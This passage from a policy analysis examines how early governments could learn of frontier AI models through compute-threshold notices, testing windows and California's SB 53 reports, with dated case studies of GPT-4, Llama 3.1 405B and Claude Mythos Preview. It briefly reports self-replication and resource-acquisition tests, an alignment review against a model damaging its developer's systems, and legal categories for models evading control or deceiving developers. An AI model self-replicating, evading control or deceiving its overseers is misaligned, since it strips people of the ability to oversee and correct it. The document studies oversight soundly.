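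OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

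The research exemption will probably be central to any such case, since the incidents happened during testing. The people who described the plans to Bloomberg said the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. If a court decided that the Act does not cover a model until it enters the market, the Commission would lose much of its legal basis for demanding notice during training, and notice before release would depend largely on developers' goodwill.

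## Three models dated stage by stage

The European Commission does not publish the dates of the notices it receives, and BIS never collected a quarterly filing, so there is no public record of how early either kind of notice arrives. A rough substitute is to work out when a government would have learned through each channel about models whose development is partly public. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have published enough dates to attempt this for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Mythos Preview.

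The calculations treat every rule as if it had been in force throughout, although most were not:

- The US plan notice is a filing under BIS's proposed quarterly rule, from a company that settles on its run at least six months ahead.
- The EU notice comes from a provider that leaves it late. It either estimates its compute the day before training and takes the full two weeks to notify, or waits until the run crosses 10^25 FLOP and then takes two weeks.
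- Institute testing lasts four weeks, as long as METR had with GPT-5.
- The 30-day window runs its full length and assumes that the model qualifies, which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B almost certainly would not by the standards of 2026.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, and spent much of that time on testing and safety training. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50. One group, which was then part of the Alignment Research Center and later became METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own, and found they could not do so effectively.

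OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training start date, hardware or compute. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported in 2023 that the run used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. OpenAI never confirmed this, but at 34% of peak, 25,000 A100s perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 95 days, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the model. If the run took 95 days and ended in mid-August, it started around 12 May 2022.

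BIS would have received no notice of GPT-4, because the run used only about a fifth of the American rule's 10^26 threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, the filing of 15 January 2022 would have covered the run, 14 months before release. The EU notice would have come eight to nine and a half months before release, between 25 May, if OpenAI had made its estimate just before training, and about 10 July, if it had waited until the run crossed the EU threshold.

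A four-week test of GPT-4 would have started on 14 February 2023. By then people outside OpenAI were already using the model, because Microsoft had put it into a preview of its Bing search engine on 7 February. Microsoft did not confirm that the preview used GPT-4 until the day of the model's official release. The 30-day window would have opened on 8 January if officials had treated the Bing preview as the first release, and on 12 February otherwise.

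OpenAI also knew something about GPT-4's abilities before training was far along. According to its technical report, it predicted the model's final loss, a measure of average error, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Officials would have learned more than the size of the run from a notice that included these forecasts. But OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

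### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published far more about its training run, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter and token gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta reports. The run used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its peak. The duration formula then gives

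3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. Spread over 16,384 chips, that is 78 days, about a sixth longer than the formula predicts. Breakdowns probably explain much of the difference. In one 54-day stretch, Meta logged 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, though the chips still spent more than 90% of the time training. The chips also ran more slowly in the last phase, when the model learned to handle very long texts. The formula therefore slightly underestimates the training time for a well-run cluster.

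Meta did not publish the start date, but its announcements narrow the range. On 18 April 2024, when it released two smaller Llama 3 models, it said that one with more than 400 billion parameters was still training. A 78-day run still under way on that date cannot have begun before 31 January. Meta released the finished model on 23 July, after six rounds of post-training. If those rounds took at least seven weeks, pretraining began by the middle of March.

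BIS would again have received no notice of the run. It would not have heard about the hardware either, because Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, whose peak of 2.4 × 10^19 operations a second is about a quarter of the threshold for reporting clusters. If the threshold for runs had been 10^25 operations, BIS would have had nine months' warning from the October 2023 filing.

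If Meta had made its estimate just before training, the EU notice would have arrived between 13 February and 28 March. The run would have crossed 10^25 on about its 21st day, so if Meta had waited until then, the notice would have arrived between 6 March and 19 April. Across both cases, the lead time would have been three to five months. The latest date, 19 April, is the day after Meta publicly announced the model.

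Meta's announcement was in some ways better than a formal notice, because it included test results from a 15 April checkpoint. An early assistant version of the model scored 84.1% on HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems, and 57.8% on MATH, which consists of competition problems. The July release scored 89.0% and 73.8%, although Meta had changed how it prompted the model on MATH. A government relying on the checkpoint would have estimated the model's programming ability fairly accurately but substantially underestimated its mathematical ability.

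A four-week test would have started on 25 June, and a 30-day review on 23 June. The August 2026 framework would reportedly have excluded Llama 3.1 405B because it is an open-weight model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has not published the training dates or training compute of Claude Mythos Preview. The first firm date is 24 February 2026, when the company made an early version available for internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that early indications during training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. A government that regularly interviewed the company's researchers, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes, might have learned of this concern in January or February.

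On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced the model, withheld it from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The decision did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so an official could not have predicted it by studying the policy.

Any start date for training is a rough estimate. If pretraining took one to three months, and the early version then had between two weeks and two months of post-training, pretraining began between late September 2025 and about 10 January 2026. Training compute was plausibly between that of Llama 3.1 405B and that of Grok 4, or about 4 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and more likely in the lower part of that range. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took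 less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was one of them.

BIS would have received a plan notice only if this unpublished number was above 10^26. In that case, BIS would have learned of the run on 15 April or 15 July 2025, nine to twelve months before the partners got the model. Even if Anthropic had decided on the run at the last moment, the filing of 15 January 2026 would have included it, whichever start date in the range is right. That filing was due 40 days before internal use and 82 days before the announcement.

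The date of the EU notice depends less on the total, because every figure in the range is well above 10^25. A provider that waited to notify the Commission would have done so between early October 2025 and about 1 February 2026, two to six months before the partner release. The EU duty was in force by then. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its models in Europe, but it is not public whether or when it notified the Commission of this model.

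Government organisations were among the outside testers, according to the system card. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Neither document gives the date AISI received the model. If no outsider had the model before Anthropic's staff did, AISI had it for at most six weeks before the announcement. A 30-day window before the partner release would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after internal use began.

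The table lists the date on which each channel would have alerted a government.

| Channel | GPT-4, released 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, released 23 July 2024 | Mythos Preview, given to partners 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plan notice, threshold 10^26 | None | None | April or July 2025 if above 10^26, otherwise none |
| US plan notice, threshold lowered to 10^25 | January 2022 | October 2023 | April or July 2025 |
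| EU notice from a late provider | 25 May to 10 July 2022 | 13 February to 19 April 2024 | October 2025 to 1 February 2026 |
| Four weeks of institute testing | 14 February 2023 | 25 June 2024 | 10 March 2026 |
| 30-day window | 8 January or 12 February 2023 | 23 June 2024 | 8 March 2026 |

Mythos Preview never had a wide release, so its lead times run to the partner release. The public first got a model at this level on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and measuring to that date adds 63 days to each figure. Fable 5 was a new model with the same weights as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, plus filters for cybersecurity and biology. When the cyber filter detects a risky request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models therefore rates Fable 5 as similar to Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, and Mythos 5 as modestly better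 than Mythos Preview. The card describes breaking through the filters as extremely difficult but possible.

The public had Fable 5 for three days before the US export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to take both models offline. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and released the 5.2 versions on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing security or biomedical research to apply for the Mythos version. As a result, seven months after the first announcement, a far wider group could use a model of this kind without the extra filters.

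### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is the best available evidence of how much a head start helps. The partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and after a month most had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, puts the total at more than 10,000. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

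Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as serious. People at security firms, and in a few cases at Anthropic, then had to check them. They assessed 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious bugs, and they had fixed 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

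Part of the delay comes from industry convention. The finder of a new flaw keeps it private for up to 90 days while the software's maker writes a fix, or for about 45 days after a fix appears, so that users have time to install it. Even a bug that Anthropic reported on the day it announced the model could have stayed unfixed until 6 July within this convention. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the head start was shorter than one normal disclosure period. The filters on Fable 5 therefore mattered, because they kept most of the new hacking skill from the public while repairs continued.

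On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI found that it too could complete one of the long simulated attacks. When one developer holds back a model, defenders may have only until its closest competitor releases a similar one to prepare.

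By autumn the backlog was far larger. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger held 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded just 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

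These figures understate what the project achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, and that the ledger omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. Anthropic also acknowledges that it misses some fixes maintainers make without a public advisory. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total for open-source fixes. The evidence suggests that organisations with paid engineers used the time well and that volunteers could not.

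An earlier warning could have helped with the shortage, by May, of people to check reports and write fixes, although nobody could have searched for these particular flaws before the model existed. A government that knew in the autumn of 2025 that a much larger or better model was coming could have paid for more maintainers and pressed companies to install updates faster, without knowing how good the model would be at hacking. In May, Anthropic advised defenders to shorten patch cycles, require multi-factor authentication and keep thorough logs, and noted that none of this was new.

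### How long runs last and how long models stay inside

Training runs have varied much less in length than in the amount of computation they used. BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international group of researchers trained on 384 chips in 2022, took almost four months. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in under two months in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B took 78 days, less time than BLOOM, although it used roughly 100 times as much computation. GPT-4 reportedly took about 95 days. If a large model's training time is unknown, two to four months is a reasonable first guess for pretraining, which also fits Epoch AI's figure of up to 90 days for recent large runs.

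It is a weaker guess for late 2026. No leading American developer has published the length of a recent run, and the largest clusters could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in two weeks. Plans also change. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A plan notice filed in October would have given too early a start date for that run, so the government would have had more time than the notice indicated.

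The time between a usable model and its release varies more. It was about seven months for GPT-4. Meta had a working assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B at least 99 days before release, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners did. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and competition may have shortened the more recent gaps. If a developer never releases a model, this period has no end, and by late 2026 there were several such models.

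*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December article by Anthropic's chief science officer, has a chart that includes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 lists their scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The released models' scores come from the same chart.

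| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | Released |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 | Unreleased |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 | Unreleased |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 | Released |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 | Unreleased, Anthropic's strongest in internal use |

Anthropic therefore had a stronger model in September than the one it released on 9 November. By early December, it had kept the September model internal for at least nine weeks, longer than it kept Mythos Preview internal before releasing it to partners. Anthropic may never release the September model, since a developer can use an internal model for research and then replace it.

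The scores also show roughly how far released models trail internal ones. Anthropic's best released model improved by 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or 1.9 points a month. The November internal model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, so at that pace released models would need more than three and a half months to catch up. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November that predicted text better than its best public one. Under a rule tied to release, a government could have received no notice of any of these unreleased models.

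### Converting months into capability

A month of warning is more useful when models are improving slowly, because the new model will be closer to the ones officials already know. One way to measure that gap is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR found in November 2026 that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months, which is about 1.2 for one month and 3.2 for six.

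At that time, the best public models could manage tasks of up to about 27 hours. If the trend continues, a government that receives a notice six months before a release should expect a model that can manage tasks of about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks. If it first hears of the model one month before release, it should expect about 33 hours.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then revised its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The table shows how much capabilities grow between a notice and the release under each estimate.

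| Time from notice to release | Doubling every 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | Doubling every 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | Doubling every 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10 |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a notice of a month or less. At nine months, it changes the forecast from a model that handles tasks about twice as long to one that handles tasks nearly six times as long. Suppose BIS had received a plan notice for Mythos Preview in July 2025. Using the eight-month doubling time, which was still AISI's estimate that November, officials would have expected cyber horizons to roughly double by the following April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded"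 even the faster trend that AISI adopted in February, so officials would have had plenty of time to prepare but would have prepared for a weaker model.

The same calculation applies to models used inside a company. At METR's rate, the horizon grows about 1.3-fold in the 42 days that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its partners did. It almost doubles in the 105 days between the start of internal use and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's November internal model had a lead of about three and a half months at the pace of the company's public releases, which also equals roughly one doubling.

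A model's horizon is an imperfect measure of danger, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, a model that succeeds half the time is unreliable, and individual models can land well above or below the trend. But moderate growth can matter a great deal when it takes a model's horizon past the length of a particular task. If cyber tasks followed the same pattern, a model with a 12-hour horizon would usually fail at The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, and a model six months further along the trend, with a horizon of about 38 hours, would usually succeed.

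## Capable models trained below the thresholds

Advance notice can give a government months of warning, but only about training runs large enough to require it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute its models take. A notification threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like the one in the 2023 US order, would have produced no notice of these models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would have covered any that used more than 10^25, but Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so some may have used less than that too.

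McCandlish has clarified that the low figures include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The EU's method could still give higher totals, because it also counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training data. Anthropic has not explained how it treats that computation.

Anthropic has not named the models either. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, guesses in a reply to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below 10^26 operations, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. The new guess assumes half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which gives about a quarter as many operations. Under the American rule, an official who relied on the earlier estimate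 would have expected a notice that never arrived.

Kaplan goes further in the article that accompanied the disclosure. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. The forecast comes from a company with its own position on where the threshold should be, but the 2026 models make it believable.

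### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already released strong models below both thresholds two years earlier. Its V3 model, released on 26 December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The training cluster of 2,048 H800 chips had about 2% of the peak speed that required reporting under the 2023 US order, which did not cover DeepSeek anyway.

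On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. V3 had solved 39.2% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8%, slightly more than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek later estimated that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had used. The total computation for both was still far below 10^25 operations.

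Investors were so surprised that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. People who followed DeepSeek's releases had less reason to be surprised, because the company had opened a preview of its reasoning model to the public on 20 November and published a detailed report on V3 in December. They had two months of warning, to which a compute-based filing would have added nothing.

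R1 matched a level of capability that OpenAI had already reached with o1, released the month before. A government would have wanted to know in advance that a Chinese company would soon let anyone download a model of that standard. This is a common way for a compute threshold to fail. The first company to reach a capability may need a very large run, but others can then reach it with small ones.

### How fast the required computation falls

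Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability first takes C operations, the threshold is T, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then the time until a developer can reach that capability without crossing the threshold is

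months = 12 × ln(C / T) / ln(g)

A capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP therefore needs only 10^25 FLOP about 15 months later. The table also shows the result for a slower rate of threefold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate in its work on the length of training runs.

| Computation when the capability first appears | Months until it takes 10^26, at sixfold a year | Months until it takes 10^25, at sixfold a year | Months until it takes 10^25, at threefold a year |
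|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 7 | 23 | 37 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 11 | 26 | 43 |

The middle row matches a figure that Nesov uses for Fable 5. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods have made training about three times as efficient, a developer would now need 10^26 for an equally capable model, and more for one as good as Fable 5.2. Nesov offers this as a partial answer to backslashN, who fears that Anthropic's disclosure undermines most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. On Nesov's figures, the most dangerous known capabilities still need large runs, but both figures are guesses, and the margin disappears within months.

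The sixfold rate may not hold for small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, "mixture of experts", the design that lets a model like V3 use only some of its parameters at a time, improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. An estimate based on the largest runs would then understate how long a developer with a tenth of the computation needs to catch up, and greatly understate it for one with a hundredth. I expect the 15 months to be too short for most followers.

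### Several jumps from one pretraining run

A single pretraining run can also produce several successively better models. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The equal losses suggest that nearly all the improvement came after pretraining, though they don't prove that the three models share a base model. If they do, a government would have received one notice before the first model and none about the other two.

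OpenAI's models show a larger jump. GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same loss and o3's was only slightly lower, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the same index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three and scored 137. It is also the only OpenAI model of that period that probably passed 10^26 operations. Under the American rule, the government might have been notified about GPT-4.5 but not about o3, which scored 12 points higher.

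The pattern may be general. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Developers were also building bigger clusters and collecting better data, so the timing alone does not prove what caused the change.

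Whether a rule counts post-training therefore matters much more than it did when legislators chose the thresholds. The table includes California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most capable models, because it uses the same number as the 2023 order, although it does not require notice of planned runs.

| Rule | Threshold | Does post-training count? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 per model | Probably, since the order counts everything used to train the model |
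| BIS proposal of 2024 | 10^26 per run | Unclear, since a developer could call reinforcement learning a separate run |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 per model | Yes, along with the generation of private training data |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 per model | Yes, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting post-training computation toward the thresholds. They wrote that the known relationships between computation and performance were based on pretraining, and that post-training usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to measure repeatedly. The first two reasons have weakened as companies have put more computation into reinforcement learning. The third still applies to small firms that adapt other people's models,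 but leading developers already track how their computing clusters are used.

Counting post-training compute would require developers to give notice of more models, but it may not give earlier warning. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and later decides to use as much again for reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26, but the developer may not know that it will until months after training began. The EU's rules also require no new notice for a further jump once a model is above their threshold. A government could require an update whenever post-training adds, say, another 10% to a model's total compute. Even that might miss large gains, because DeepSeek roughly doubled V3's score in that mathematics competition by using about 5% more compute to produce R1.

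### How many notices a lower threshold brings

A lower threshold catches more of the models that warrant scrutiny, but also many that don't. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. It forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% range of 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range of 45 to 148).

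The forecast projects that the computation used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of that computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

If the count grew at a steady rate from 30 to the forecast median of 165, about 65 models would be above 10^25 in early December 2026, less than halfway through the forecast period. The ends of the forecast range give 53 and 86. The same calculation gives about 11 models above 10^26, with a range of 8 to 14.

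Outsiders cannot check either forecast properly because neither the leading companies nor the Commission publishes the necessary data. The figure for 10^25 looks attainable. Anthropic alone released Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in 2026, and several competitors work at a similar pace. The figure for 10^26 is more doubtful now that most Claude models have turned out to be below that threshold. If other developers use similarly little compute, the figure is too high, and outside estimates may put some models above the threshold that are actually below it.

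The number of notices would differ from the number of models in any case. Kumar and Manning point out that the laws do not cover models offered only in other countries and may cover companies that modify someone else's model. The EU treats all versions from one pretraining run as one model, which reduces the number of notices, while runs that never lead to a release would increase it.

On the median path, about 100 more models would pass 10^25 between now and the end of 2028, or four a month. Most would probably be no more dangerous than models already on sale. Even the 36-person unit at the AI Office could handle four short notices a month if each led to a phone call and a few questions, but four full evaluations a month might overwhelm it.

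Letting the threshold rise with the largest run could keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would cover a median of only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. But a single run of 3 × 10^27, which one of the biggest sites could complete in about 90 days, would raise it to 3 × 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models would no longer be covered. Such a rule would keep officials' workload stable but miss the models that efficiency gains produce. Developers would also have trouble applying it, since they may not know how large a competitor's secret run was.

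### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler never claimed that compute measures danger. Their case is that a regulator needs some cheap way of deciding which models to examine, and that compute has practical advantages over the alternatives:

- A developer can estimate it before training, when there is nothing yet to test.
- It is a single number that costs little to calculate.
- A developer that cuts computation to stay below the line usually ends up with a weaker model.
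- A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data.
- It rises with spending, so the burden falls mostly on rich companies.

A model above the threshold would then get closer scrutiny, including tests, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger, but they come too late to be the first step.

A first filter must miss few capable models, because nobody scrutinises the ones it misses. False alarms matter less, because later scrutiny corrects them. The 10^26 threshold no longer works as the only trigger, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below it, even though their developer was not trying to avoid a rule.

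The claim about avoidance has weakened most. In 2024 it was reasonable to say that less computation meant a worse model. That is still true if a developer's methods stay the same, but a developer whose methods improve sixfold a year can cut computation and improve the model in the same year. Heim and Koessler foresaw this and gave it as a reason to lower thresholds over time. They expected gradual change, but governments have not lowered thresholds fast enough to match even that. The EU's threshold has stood at 10^25 since the AI Act came into force in August 2024. If methods have improved sixfold a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability has fallen about 65-fold since then.

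Checking is also harder at lower thresholds. About 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a month, and far more organisations own or rent a cluster of that size than one ten times larger. For this reason, the commenter backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances and governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters suffice, governments have to monitor many more. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so any pause could not last as long.

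The core of the argument still holds, but less strongly. At 10^25 the filter probably still catches the main models of the leading American companies, and a notice remains the only formal signal that can arrive before there is a model to test. Those companies tend to use efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones, so their largest runs may stay above 10^25 for years. The filter is least useful for followers such as DeepSeek. Heim and Koessler themselves recommended adding other measures if computation became a worse guide, which it had by late 2026. A regulator could add the developer's size, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for the US review, or the results of capability tests like those in the June order.

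### The dispute over where to set the line

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and adding a test of revenue or research spending, so that only large developers are covered. The December disclosure supports that argument because it shows how much a 10^26 threshold misses.

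David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that a lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that comes to $14 million, against $140 million for 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with good investors can afford the smaller sum, and cheaper chips will let more of them afford it each year. Sacks is therefore right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its own would also cover developers much smaller than the largest AI companies.

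BIS's reporting rule might have taken eight weeks of an employee's time each year, a minor burden for a company that has just spent $14 million on one run. The burden of compliance is a stronger objection to laws that also require audits and safety plans at the same threshold. California may move in that direction. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November report to the governor recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment.

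Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the two thresholds in SB 53 for giving the law a clear, narrow scope, though it concedes that the definition of a frontier model could be better. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. Efficiency is improving sixfold a year, so a threshold can lose most of its original meaning between a review and the resulting law.

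Anthropic's second test answers most of Sacks's objection because it would exempt start-ups with modest revenue and research budgets. Research spending is a useful alternative to revenue because a revenue test alone would miss a well-funded newcomer that has trained a powerful model but sold nothing. Neither test would have covered DeepSeek's V3 or R1, because both models were below the 10^25 threshold. Lowering the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 would include them, but it would also cover runs that cost around $4 million, which would make Sacks's objection much harder to answer.

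## Reports on internal use, compute allocation and training loss

Long before releasing a model, a developer can see how well it predicts text, what staff already use it for, and whether it speeds up their research, as well as how much computation went into it. A government with this information could learn of improvements that don't involve a new training run above a threshold. California law requires developers to provide some of it, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing other parts voluntarily.

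### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, it requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

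This duty covers the stage that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out, but a quarterly summary can arrive too late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the first partners received it. If filings are 91 days apart and internal use starts at a random point between them, the chance of a filing during those 42 days is 46%. A filing on 31 March would have come a week before the partner release and ten weeks before the public release of Fable 5. If a model stays internal for more than three months, at least one filing is due before its release.

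Officials may also learn little from the summary about upcoming models. The law does not require a release date or test scores, and the summary covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, so Anthropic could have used them internally without mentioning them to the state.

The law's other reports come later. By the day it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. These disclosures give no lead time before release. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the qualifying incidents involve actual death or injury, or a model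 that deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July might not qualify.

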